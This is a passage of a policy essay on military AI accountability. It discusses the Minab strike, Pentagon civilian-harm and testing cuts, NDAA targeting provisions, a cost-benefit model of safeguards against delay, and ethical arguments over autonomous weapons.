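Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, reaches a similar view by comparing Minab with the Afghan strikes in Kunduz and Kabul. She argues that the Pentagon's procedure for choosing targets is deeply flawed, and that blaming the software would distract from fixing that procedure. She cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. She still thinks AI can do harm, because it spreads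 bad data faster and adds automation bias to the confirmation bias that misled people in the two Afghan strikes.

One of Crootof's examples is doubtful. She says the USS Vincennes's combat system mislabelled the Iranian airliner as a fighter and the crew deferred to it. Kahn and colleagues say the system was right and the crew overruled it. The ship's recordings fit their account better, because they showed the airliner climbing while the crew reported it descending. On either account, though, the fault was in how the crew and the system worked together, which supports Crootof's main point.

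Her argument and Filler's refute a narrow version of accountability-by-design, in which engineers add a log and a better screen but nothing else in the army changes. The wider version also has to cover the target database, the staff who check it, the inquiry after a strike and the rules on penalties. Critics can fairly reply that an institution that does not want consequences will not create a system for imposing them, or will dismantle it later.

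### The civilian-harm offices

In August 2022, under President Biden, the Pentagon published a plan for reducing civilian harm. According to Crootof, it then issued a formal policy, hired about 166 people and set up institutions to carry it out. The aim was partly military, since attacks on the wrong targets also waste weapons.

Crootof writes that after Hegseth took over in 2025, the department scrapped the policies, eliminated the positions and closed the institutions. Mehr, apparently relying on Bloomberg, reports that Central Command's civilian-harm team fell from ten people to one, and that nobody on it reviewed the Minab site before the attack. Even with sixty working days to prepare, one person would have had to clear about seventeen targets a day to cover the thousand that American forces hit in the first 24 hours.

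Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in 2026 that the command was still working to improve civilian-harm mitigation, and in October it held a symposium on this with technical experts and some allies. A symposium can spread good practice, but it is not a check on target lists. Congress required the Pentagon by law in 2022 to have a centre for civilian protection, but the law evidently has not kept people working there.

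### Making consequences harder to avoid

Supporters can reply that the steps after an attack also need designing, and that as few of them as possible should depend on the goodwill of the people under investigation. One way to do this is with a trigger, a rule that opens an inquiry automatically. In the invented case, the army might have to open an inquiry, without any general's agreement, within 24 hours of a credible report from its own sensors or from outside that an attack had killed a civilian.

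This would produce a large but feasible number of inquiries. If one in a hundred of the 13,000 targets in the Iran campaign led to a credible report, there would be 130 inquiries. If a team of three spent four months on each, finishing them all in a year would take about 130 people, fewer than the Pentagon once hired to reduce civilian harm. The weak point is the word "credible", because an army could decide that reports from local journalists never qualify. The law would therefore have to list the kinds of source that do.

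The same trigger should preserve the evidence. Software could copy the target file, logs, video and model version to a store that the unit can't edit, before a routine update deletes any of them. For Minab, that would include the analysts' 2019 notes and a list of who could have read them. Democrats, who won November's elections and take over the majority in January, may be more eager to see this material than the present leaders of Congress.

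Investigators need evidence, independence and the right instructions. After an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March, an Army inquiry produced a report of nearly 400 pages and recommended no disciplinary action. An official explained that the inquiry had examined the circumstances of the attack, and that identifying misconduct would have required a different type of inquiry, according to IBTimes UK's *Army Inquiry Recommends No Disciplinary Action Over US Soldiers' Deaths in Kuwait*. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reported that some of the families complained of a lack of accountability and that a wounded officer asked Congress for an independent investigation. The problem therefore affects a military's own soldiers as well as foreign victims. A trigger should open an inquiry that can make findings about individuals,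 and someone outside the chain of command should decide on penalties, or at least publish reasons when commanders impose none.

Deadlines work only if the institution can't choose when they start to run. The House Armed Services Committee wants the Minab report within 30 days of its completion. Those 30 days don't begin while the Pentagon says the investigation is continuing. A limit of 180 days from the strike would have expired on 27 August, almost ten weeks before the elections. Some investigations need longer, so the law could allow an extension if the institution submits an interim report of the facts established so far.

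As in Crootof's war-torts proposal, compensation need not wait until someone is found guilty. A fund could pay families once it was clear whose missile had hit them, while the inquiry continued. The Pentagon could have paid the families in Minab in the spring.

A legislature can also make money conditional on compliance. The defence act for 2026 withheld a quarter of the defence secretary's travel budget until the Pentagon gave Congress unedited videos of its strikes on alleged drug boats. The Senate's draft for 2027 restricts officials' travel until they meet various objectives (Field 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*). Such conditions are unusually practical because they take effect without proof of anyone's guilt. But losing travel funds is a small penalty, and a determined secretary might travel less rather than comply.

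Cutting off money for operations would hurt more, so Congress rarely does it. In December, Senate Democrats were pressing for a ban on funding offensive operations against Iran without authorisation from Congress, and for a requirement to give notice of defensive ones within three days. "To use the power of the purse to stop a war is unusual," Senator Tim Kaine said in WSOC-TV's *Democrats see new leverage to restrict Trump’s war in Iran*. Democrats acknowledge that the administration might try to get around the ban, and Trump already calls the war defensive. A condition on targeting software could fail in the same way if officials were free to decide what counted as compliance.

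### The 2027 defence bill

Congress could write some of these duties into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law on defence policy. The House passed its version by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a different version by 18 votes to 9 in June (MeriTalk, *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*), but a vote to begin debating it failed in July.

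The table also draws on Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* and MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

| Subject | House version | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| AI in targeting | Extend Directive 3000.09 to AI that supports planning, develops targets or recommends attacks | No use of AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment" |
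| Incidents | A programme to track and fix AI problems across the whole department | Reports on incidents involving autonomous weapons |
| Testing and deployment | A framework for approving and deploying AI models faster | Some of the directive's testing rules become law, and Congress receives details of AI safety tests |
| Minab | Final report to the House committee within 30 days of completion | Language to compel release of this and other civilian-harm reports |

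The House's targeting provision would fill an important gap, because the directive does not clearly cover software like Maven. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it would be a "big change", but the Pentagon would still write the rules. The Senate's prohibition would have the force of law, but it uses the directive's best-known phrase and, as NOTUS notes, does not spell out what the judgement would look like. People approved the strike on Minab, but a court or committee would struggle to say whether they exercised an "appropriate" level of judgement.

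Neither incident provision clearly covers the Minab strike. A Tomahawk sent to coordinates that people approved is not an autonomous weapon, so the Senate's rule probably wouldn't apply. The House's programme covers problems that arise from AI systems, but the Pentagon could call an outdated database an intelligence failure. Both provisions depend on what kind of technology failed, which may take months to find out, whereas a rule triggered by civilian deaths would apply on the first day.

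The Senate's approach would allow more outside scrutiny of testing because Congress would see details of the results. A final bill could combine the House's broader coverage with the Senate's disclosure.

By 3 December 2026, none of these provisions had become law, and negotiators had not published a final text. Richman (2026) reported in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* that John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said that day that talks were continuing and the text might appear over the weekend. Negotiators can drop even a proposal that both chambers support. The House and Senate versions would both let the armed forces repair more of their own equipment, but Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that the chairman of the House committee doubted in November that major reforms of this kind would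 reach the final bill.

He has also signalled doubts about a new command for autonomous warfare, which the Senate's version would authorise. The Pentagon still plans to establish the command by October 2027 and choose a nominee to lead it by early January, under milestones set in a memo published on 3 December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

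## Delay, cost and military rivals

The inquiries, tests and reports that Congress is considering would all take time and money. Some critics, many of them inside defence ministries, argue that a country with capable enemies can't afford them. Their argument has three premises:

1. Accountability measures delay the fielding of new systems.
2. The delay costs the country a military advantage.
3. Rivals will not accept the same burden, so they will gain what a careful country loses.

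The Department of War (2026) accepted most of this reasoning in its AI strategy, a memo that Hegseth issued on 9 January. He wrote that military AI would be a race and that "speed wins". He said officials had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment usually means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it.) He listed testing and certification, along with obstacles in contracting and hiring, among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate. According to Air University, he said the same month that the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

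Hegseth gave no figures for either kind of risk, and his ranking can't be right for every system the strategy covers. These include both chatbots for three million staff and AI agents for anything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Someone can rewrite a bad letter drafted by a chatbot, but nobody can undo a strike on a school that an AI agent helped carry out.

He also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and may waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The 2023 directive on autonomous weapons is department policy, so the board could arguably waive parts of it. That is a good reason to turn some of the directive's testing rules into law, as the Senate has proposed.

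### Reviews and tests

Additional Protocol I requires its member states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the treaty, but the Pentagon has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974. A lawyer reviewing a munition might ask whether soldiers can aim it at a specific military target. For an AI weapon, she also needs test results showing how often it misidentifies objects and in what surroundings. Reading the results takes little time, but if nobody has done the tests, she has to wait for them. Governments rarely publish their weapons reviews, so outsiders can't tell how long they usually take.

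Testing costs much more, because it needs ranges, aircraft, ammunition and troops. Engineers first check whether a weapon meets its specifications. Ordinary soldiers then use it in realistic conditions, often against colleagues who play the enemy. American law generally forbids full production of a major weapon until this second stage, called operational testing, is complete.

Testing can be worth the expense. In 1985 the US defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, cancelled the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun because it had performed badly in tests. The Army had already spent about $1.8 billion on the gun, and would have bought hundreds more without the tests. But the tests would have saved more money if they had exposed the problems earlier.

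In 2015 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded that oversight of operational testing had caused few significant disputes and only limited increases in cost and schedule. This counts against the critics, but the finding is old and mostly concerns conventional weapons. Three months of testing adds little to the ten years it takes to build a ship, but an AI model may be out of date after three months. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models to reach military users within 30 days of public release.

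### Where the time goes

Much of the delay in fielding equipment has nothing to do with accountability. In the U.S. Army's *JIATF-401 marks 100 days of counter-drone operations*, Major Anthony Padalino of the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said his team took less than 60 days to work out what equipment the southern border needed, a process that traditionally takes two or three years. This is the task force's own account, but if it is even roughly right, a ten-day legal review would add about 1 per cent to the traditional process.

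In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande want the United States to move faster, but they mostly blame delays on poor organisation rather than accountability requirements. They say each service builds its own version of the software that coordinates drones, sensors and weapons, and manufacturers add further incompatible versions. In their view, the United States already has enough money and talent.

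Approvals sometimes cause delay. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found more than 20 Pentagon documents on using counter-drone equipment within the United States and its territories, some of which contradicted one another. DefenseScoop reported the inspector general's conclusion that a large percentage of installations had no approval to use such equipment. A commander with an unknown drone over his base might therefore have been unable to stop it, which is the kind of harm critics fear. Contradictory rules also make accountability harder, because a forum can't easily judge an officer if nobody knows which rule applied to him. Clearer rules would therefore help with the critics' concern about delay and make it easier to hold officers accountable.

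Hegseth tried to speed up these approvals in a memo of 28 September 2026. The memo requires officials to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). The department's release, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, sets a target of completing legal reviews "generally within 10 days" after the lawyers receive the information they need. The table compares the memo's targets with the task force's figures for the border.

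| Step | Previous time | New time or target |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what equipment the border needs | Two or three years | Under 60 days, by the task force's account |
| Permission to run tested software on military networks | Months | Days or weeks |
| Legal review of a counter-drone weapon | Not public | Generally 10 days |
| Response from an official with power to approve | No common deadline reported | 30 days, after which the requester must notify the secretary's office |

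ExecutiveGov adds that any official who refuses a request must send a signed explanation to the task force, and that every approval hurdle needs a responsible owner, a deadline and a route for escalation.

This applies accountability-by-design to delay, with a named actor, a record, a forum and a superior who can impose consequences. The department evidently thinks that officials behave differently when they have to explain themselves, as supporters of accountability-by-design have argued.

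However, neither account of the memo mentions a signed explanation for approvals. An official who has to justify every refusal but no approval will tend to approve doubtful requests. Hegseth could correct this by requiring signed explanations for both and having the same office examine approvals that lead to accidents. The department's release does say that the memo does not authorise breaking the law or compromising the safety of the public or service members.

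The ten days also don't begin until the lawyers have the information they need, so a lawyer who thinks the test data are inadequate can ask for more. This protects her only if her superiors don't treat the request as a delay she must answer for.

On 5 November, Hegseth issued a corrected copy of his counter-drone guidance. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials must now record any delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction". According to a footnote, the correction removed references to a deputy general counsel, so the ten-day target presumably still stands. Completed legal reviews now reach the department's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. This may be quicker, but the adviser works for the task force, whose job is to speed things up.

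An incident in Texas shows why some coordination is worth the delay. According to The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland*, border officers at Fort Bliss used a Pentagon laser in February 2026 to shoot down metallic party balloons that they had mistaken for drug cartels' drones. Nobody had coordinated the laser's use with the Federal Aviation Administration, which then temporarily closed the airspace within 11 miles of El Paso's airport.

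Rushing can also slow a military down later. The Department of Defense admitted in an earlier counter-drone strategy that its first rush to buy equipment had produced "many non-integrated, redundant solutions", which made it harder to keep up with the threat.

### Cuts to the testing office

The Pentagon has also cut the staff who check its weapons. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, partly because of rifles that jammed in Vietnam and early problems with the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to drop any work not required by law and to shrink from 94 people to about 45, Military Times (2025) reported. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. That is just over 0.5 per cent of the roughly $54 billion that, according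 to CSIS, the Pentagon later requested for a single group working on autonomous warfare.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO's conclusion that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight" the office can provide.

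A letter from Senator Warren to Hegseth (2026) gives more of the auditors' figures. The office cut its oversight list from 265 programmes to 173, and its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. Warren opposes the cuts, and the figures for civilian posts make them look larger than they were, because the office had only 82 civilians at the time. Programmes per staff member, including military staff, rose from about 2.8 to 3.8. The office also lost its contractors from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that manages the Pentagon's raw test data. For about two months, staff had no access to the institute's central store of that data.

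The auditors warned that soldiers might receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". Such shortfalls damage accountability as well as safety, because a forum can't ask a commander why he accepted a weakness that nobody recorded.

A shorter list isn't necessarily a mistake, since some programmes may never have needed so much attention. But the Pentagon has not shown that the cuts brought any weapon into service sooner. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the testing office missed a deadline to tell Congress how the reorganisation had affected its work. Warren's letter says the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July.

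Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command would put the military's scattered drone programmes under a four-star headquarters with some of the powers of a military service, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). This could make responsibility clearer, because one commander would answer for choices that several services now make separately. But that commander would be under pressure to deliver drones quickly, so someone else should also judge whether they are ready.

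None of the milestones Vincent lists for setting up the command concerns testing. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, so it could require independent testers in return. The planners expected difficulty with Congress and wrote that, without legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

### What rivals are doing

Armies can already attack people without a human choosing each target, as Ukraine did in a test with ten autonomous drones. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) places the test near Bakhmut in 2024. The drones' developer, Kokhanovskyy, described the test to New Scientist two years later, at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to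 kill Russian soldiers*.

The account depends heavily on a man who makes drones, and it describes only one test. That test shows that an army can attack this way, but not that doing so gives it a lasting advantage. Ukraine has had strong reasons to repeat the attack if it worked well, though it may have done so in secret. If everything in the area was going to die, civilians' safety depended entirely on whoever chose the area.

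According to Bondar and Mande, a strike by a single small drone typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, a sensor operator, an engineer and a commander, and drones now carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides. An army that could replace most of those people with software would gain a great deal. A long delay in fielding such software could therefore hurt an army, at least one that is short of soldiers.

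The paper also says that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from every engagement". Earlier, however, it says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, and that Russia has come closest with a model called the V2U. The more cautious statement fits the evidence better. It is also unclear how much Russia gains by skipping checks, since the drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia seems to have hit a wall before it reached its target.

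Russia's diplomats say that existing law is sufficient and oppose new binding rules on autonomous weapons. China's position is more ambiguous. In 2018, its delegates at the United Nations supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Their definition covered only weapons that nobody could stop once started, which excludes most of the weapons anyone is likely to build. In a 2021 position paper, China called for weapons to remain under human control and for people to be able to halt them at any time. In 2024, President Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

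Outsiders can't tell from these statements what the Chinese armed forces require of their own engineers. The claim that rivals will not accept the same burden is therefore plausible for Russia but unproven for China. Rivals can also make the same argument about the United States. According to The Cipher Brief, the United States declined to support a UN resolution on autonomous weapons because it wanted to keep its technological lead over China and Russia. Chinese officials can read that as evidence that the Americans won't accept limits.

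### When safeguards are worth the delay

A country may gain from safeguards even if its rivals have none, because it suffers from its own failures whatever its rivals do. Suppose an army has a 7 per cent chance of a serious failure, such as shooting down a friendly airliner, if it skips its safeguards, and a 2 per cent chance if it adopts them. The fall in probability, f, is 0.05. If L is the loss from such a failure and d is the value the army loses through delay, adopting the safeguards pays when

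f × L > d.

Suppose a failure causes a loss of 100 units (L) and adopting the safeguards causes a loss of 2 (d). If the safeguards reduce the chance of failure by five percentage points (f = 0.05), they prevent an average loss of 5 units, so the army should adopt them. If they reduce it by only one percentage point (f = 0.01), they prevent an average loss of 1 unit, which is less than the 2 they cause. The break-even value of f is d/L, or 0.02.

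Rivals still affect the calculation because delay is probably more harmful when they move quickly. Suppose d is 2 if they skip their own safeguards but only 0.8 if they adopt them.

| Fall in chance of failure, f | Average loss avoided | Net result if rivals skip safeguards | Net result if rivals adopt them | Best choice for the army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | +3 | +4.2 | Adopt, whatever rivals do |
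| 0.01 | 1 | −1 | +0.2 | Adopt only if rivals do |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.3 | Don't adopt |

Rivals' behaviour changes the army's best choice only in the middle row, where an agreement with them would be valuable, provided each side could check that the other was keeping it. In the top row, the army should adopt the safeguards even if its rivals never do.

Nobody knows which row describes a real army. The effect of audit logs, reviews or better approval screens on serious failures has not been measured, so f is largely a guess. L could be the price of a crashed drone or the consequences of starting a war by mistake. The harm from delay, d, might be close to zero for a planning tool in peacetime and very high for a base under attack. When Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving slowly outweigh the other risks, he in effect assumed that d is larger than f × L for military AI in general. He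 may be right about some systems, but he would need separate estimates for each kind of system.

The model also leaves out harm to foreign civilians if L counts only losses to the army and its own country, so a strike that kills a hundred children may add little to L. Suppose harm to civilians adds another 150 units to L. Then even an f of 0.01 saves 2.5 units, and the army should adopt the safeguards even if its rivals don't. Delay can kill civilians too, for example in a city waiting for air defences, so a fair calculation would add those deaths to d.

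The model also omits the effect of one country's haste on others, and the value to a family of learning why someone died, even when the explanation prevents no future failure. States that have joined Additional Protocol I must review new weapons whether or not the benefits of a review outweigh its drawbacks.

### Making the checks quicker

Supporters of accountability-by-design can reduce the loss from delay without giving up the checks. If the 2 units in the model are the loss from a 40-day review, or 0.05 units a day, a 10-day review would lose only 0.5 units. If the full review reduces the chance of failure by 0.01, the short one is worthwhile as long as it keeps more than half of that reduction. Whether it keeps that much depends on what the reviewers leave out.

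Armed forces can limit what they leave out by matching accountability requirements to risk. Under the counter-drone memo, systems that aren't weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive legal review. This seems sensible because these sensors can't fire on anyone. But people can abuse this exemption by choosing a convenient label for a system. According to Warren's letter, the auditors were concerned that the armed forces might be using rapid prototyping programmes to avoid operational testing. Only 15 of about 110 programmes on one fast route were on the testing office's list in February 2026. The requirements should therefore depend on what a system can do to people, not on the type of contract used to buy it.

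Reusing test evidence is a less risky way to save time. The memo forbids the services to repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new danger. This works well for a radar that stays the same for years but less well for a model that the army replaces every month, because each replacement may behave differently. Engineers can keep a permanent set of test cases and run every new version against it automatically, which might take only hours. After the bakery strike in the earlier example, they would add pictures of rooftop water tanks to the set, and every later version would have to pass before entering service.

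To reuse test evidence, an army must be able to find it. In its 2026 report, the GAO asked whether the Pentagon needs its own store of digital test data instead of relying on a contractor's. Staff lost access to the institute's data for two months, which suggests that it might. In December 2025, the GAO had also recommended that the Pentagon involve testers earlier, test in repeated short rounds, and use detailed simulations of particular systems. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the thirteen recommendations and partly accepted five, but according to Warren's letter, it had not acted on any of them by August.

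Interim approvals let soldiers use a system while officials finish the paperwork. The memo allows them when testing suggests that the risk is low or manageable. An interim approval should expire automatically, or it will become permanent without anyone finishing the checks. It should also limit where soldiers may use the system and name the person who accepted the remaining risk. Joint Interagency Task Force 401's *Joint Interagency Task Force Marks 6 Months With Accelerated Delivery* (2026) claims that the task force's first six months showed that "speed and accountability can coexist". But the task force is judging its own work, and it made the claim seven months before the memo. A better test would compare accidents and delivery times before and after the new rules.

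### Soldiers and allies

A weapon that arrives early is of little use if soldiers don't trust it. In a study by Kahn and colleagues, West Point cadets followed an AI adviser more often when they were told it had been thoroughly tested. This is some evidence that testing increases use, but the cadets only heard a description of the testing. An army could get the same effect by exaggerating its tests, and soldiers would then trust a bad system. Publishing the results, or at least letting officers read them, makes exaggeration harder.

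Failures can also take a working system out of service, as happened with Patriot in 2003 after it shot down friendly aircraft. Preventing those failures would have given commanders more use of the system.

Allies may also need the evidence. Britain, Germany and Australia have joined Additional Protocol I, so they must review new weapons, including those they buy from the United States. If the seller provides complete test records, their lawyers can start from those. Otherwise, each country has to repeat the tests, trust a summary or refuse the weapon. The Cove's example of the Australian commander and the ally's model suggests that shared records also matter during operations.

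The evidence that allies insist on this is weaker. NATO members agreed in 2021 that their AI should be traceable and that people should be accountable for it. But the alliance's 2025 purchase of a version of Maven took only about six months, which suggests that its members also value speed. No ally seems to have publicly refused an American AI weapon over inadequate test records. Interoperability is therefore a good reason to keep such records in a form that others can use, but it probably won't persuade a government that sees little other value in them.

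### An update during a battle

Delay is hardest to defend when the enemy changes tactics and engineers already have a remedy. Suppose an enemy gives its attack drones a new shape, and ten of them attack a base every day. The base's recognition model misses one in five, so two get through each day. Engineers retrain it overnight on pictures of the new drones and expect the new version to miss only one in twenty. If testing delays the new version by three days, about six drones would get through in that time instead of one or two.

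The commander could ask the testers to spend the first day only on the most dangerous mistake, which is confusing a friendly helicopter with a drone. If the model passes, he could authorise it for the next 48 hours everywhere except the corridor that helicopters use, while the testers finish. Outside the corridor, waiting for tests would then lead to one or two extra hits instead of between four and five.

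Those hits may still kill people whom the new model would have saved. If the commander also skips the first day of testing, he avoids those hits, but he may not learn that the model misidentifies helicopters as drones until it shoots down a helicopter.

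## Whether design makes unacceptable weapons acceptable

Some critics would object to weapons that choose whom to kill even if an army tested every model, kept every record and disciplined every careless officer. They think supporters of accountability-by-design are answering the wrong question, because a government should ask whether anyone ought to use a weapon before asking who will be accountable for it.

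Critics make three different arguments for this objection and often conflate them. The dignity argument is that a machine wrongs a person by killing him, even if he is a lawful target. The legitimacy argument is that safeguards make a harmful practice look respectable, so armies do more of it. The displacement argument is that officials busy checking whether a weapon complies with the rules stop asking whether the violence is justified. The legitimacy argument is a prediction about how governments behave, so evidence could refute it, but no accident statistics could refute the dignity argument.

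### Schwarz on responsibility

The displacement argument comes mainly from Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London. In an essay of 28 September, *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Schwarz, 2026), she writes that scholars have studied the ethics of military AI for at least a decade without resolving the responsibility gap in a way that takes wider moral questions seriously. She says attention has gone instead to making technology "responsible", achieving "responsibility by design" (the Global Commission's own phrase) and turning requirements for a system's lifecycle into policy. She calls these initiatives important but objects that they centre on legal compliance, when not everything lawful is ethical. She also argues that a loosely defined term like "responsible AI" may strip the substance from ethical thinking about new weapons.

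Schwarz traces "responsibility" to Latin words for pledging something in return. For her, being responsible means answering a person who addresses you, and everyone affected by an attack is part of that relation as a human being rather than a datapoint. This resembles Bovens's definition of accountability, except that his officer answers to a forum. The army in the invented case could satisfy Bovens by holding a thorough inquiry and disciplining the officer, but this would not satisfy Schwarz if no one spoke to the families.

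Schwarz would ask whether current conduct is "likely to propel us into a more violent future" rather than how to make weapons legally compliant. In the invented case, an inspector asks how old the image was, while Schwarz's question is closer to why the army wants to approve sixty targets an hour and what kind of war that produces.

Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, take the approach she criticises. They ask how armed forces can integrate AI while preserving ethical judgement and legal accountability, and the article's summary calls integration "inevitable". They consider serious limits, including human control and oversight throughout a system's life, but treating integration as inevitable leaves no reason to ask whether it should happen.

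Schwarz (2025), in *On the new demise of ethics*, argues that compliance crowds out judgement. In her account, planners turn possible civilian deaths into an estimate of "collateral damage", those civilians become data, and the officer becomes the part of the system that administers the calculation. Schwarz says that neither international humanitarian law nor the older tradition of just-war thinking was meant as a checklist, and that AI's emphasis on speed is "utterly incompatible with ethical deliberation".

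The last claim is too strong. A base commander can spend an hour with a lawyer on an authorisation that software then applies in milliseconds. Calculation also isn't always a way of avoiding ethics, since an army that never estimates how many civilians a bomb will kill doesn't take them more seriously than one that does. Her broader point still holds, because the commander and the lawyer will probably spend their hour on the radius and the speed threshold rather than on whether the war should continue.

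People inside defence institutions share some of this worry. Filler, who thinks leaders can use machines to insulate themselves morally, writes that ethical conduct in war "cannot be reduced to technical compliance". He proposes that commanders exercise better judgement. However, attention to compliance does not have to displace politics. In December 2026, members of Congress were negotiating rules for targeting software while also arguing about whether to pay for the war with Iran at all.

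### The dignity argument

The Holy See, which represents the Catholic Church in diplomacy, put the dignity argument to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026. According to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons-development* (2026), Monsignor Daniel Pacho said that when autonomous weapons become the combatants, the human capacity for moral judgement disappears, along with the burden of responsibility. He called for an immediate moratorium on developing and using lethal autonomous weapons. He also made a separate argument about consequences, that these weapons make it easier to start a conflict.

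The dignity argument can run like this:

1. Killing a person is permissible only if someone recognises him as a human being and decides that there is enough reason for his death.
2. A machine cannot do this, because it only matches sensor data to a pattern.
3. The officer who launched the machine chose a class of targets, not this person.
4. Therefore nobody made the necessary decision, and the killing wronged him.

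Much of ordinary war also fails the first premise. An artillery crew that shells a trench never sees the soldiers in it, and B., the Israeli officer, said he spent about 20 seconds on each name. A defender of the premise can reply that the crew at least chose that trench, or accept that these killings are wrong too. Schwarz seems to prefer the second answer, since she objects to killing "as a systematic process" and thinks software dehumanises people as soon as it identifies them as targets. Her view is consistent, but it implies that many decision-support systems are unacceptable, as well as autonomous weapons.

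A critic of the argument can also ask what the potential victims would want. If soldiers had a 3 per cent chance of killing someone by mistake and a machine had a 1 per cent chance, that person might well choose the machine. But states already forbid some ways of harming people regardless of such comparisons. They have banned lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, although soldiers may lawfully shoot and kill one another. However, states justified that ban mainly by the suffering that blindness causes, not by who or what decides to attack.

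### Which weapons the campaigners would ban

Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, called for a ban on developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets "without meaningful human control over individual attacks". It said that only an absolute ban could address every concern.

By November 2026 Human Rights Watch had narrowed its demands. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), it joined Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, in calling for a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit those that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, according to A News, a Turkish broadcaster. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to prohibit unpredictable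 autonomous weapons and those that directly target humans, and to restrict the development and use of the rest.

The table applies these positions to systems from earlier sections.

| System | Human Rights Watch's 2016 ban | Stop Killer Robots' ban | The Red Cross's ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base defence that fires at approaching drones | Arguably covered, since nobody controls each attack | Not covered, if people can control it | Not covered, if it is predictable |
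| Munition that searches a town for weapons stores | Covered | Covered only if people can't meaningfully control it | Covered only if it is unpredictable |
| Ukraine's ten drones, which attacked soldiers | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia | Covered | Covered only if people couldn't meaningfully control it | Covered only if it was unpredictable |
| Lavender, if an officer approves each target | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

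The clearest part of the newer proposals is the ban on targeting people. It would have protected the Russian soldiers but not necessarily the three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, because the drone that killed them was probably looking for propane tanks. Moffett (2026) argues in *Faster, not wiser* that treating all fuel canisters as targets probably amounts to a war crime anyway. A state could also say that a car-hunting drone targets only vehicles, although every moving car has a driver. A forum enforcing the other part of the bans would need test results and records to determine how predictable a weapon was and how much control people had over it.

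### If every record were complete

If an army kept a complete record of every attack and a court punished every wrongdoer, that would answer much of the criticism in earlier sections, because wrongdoers could no longer rely on secrecy or escape punishment after an inquiry. It would not help the bakery's victims, because nobody in that case did anything wrong. The state could compensate their families, but Human Rights Watch argues that compensation does not assign blame or recognise that the victims were wronged.

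In RIIAL's *IA y defensa, Taddeo*, an interview with Vatican media, the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo accepts that a state can make a general or minister legally responsible for what a machine does, but she thinks nobody can justifiably attribute moral responsibility when the machine takes a life. If she is right, a gap in moral responsibility would remain even if the courts worked perfectly. Philosophers who deny that AI creates a special gap would say that the general took on moral responsibility by launching the weapon.

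No design can answer the dignity argument and still let the machine choose whom to kill. A Russian soldier killed by one of the ten Ukrainian drones, for example, was a lawful target, so there may be no wrongdoer to punish, and a perfect log would only record that a machine selected him. Engineers could meet the objection by making the drone wait for a person to decide on each attack, but the weapon would then no longer be autonomous.

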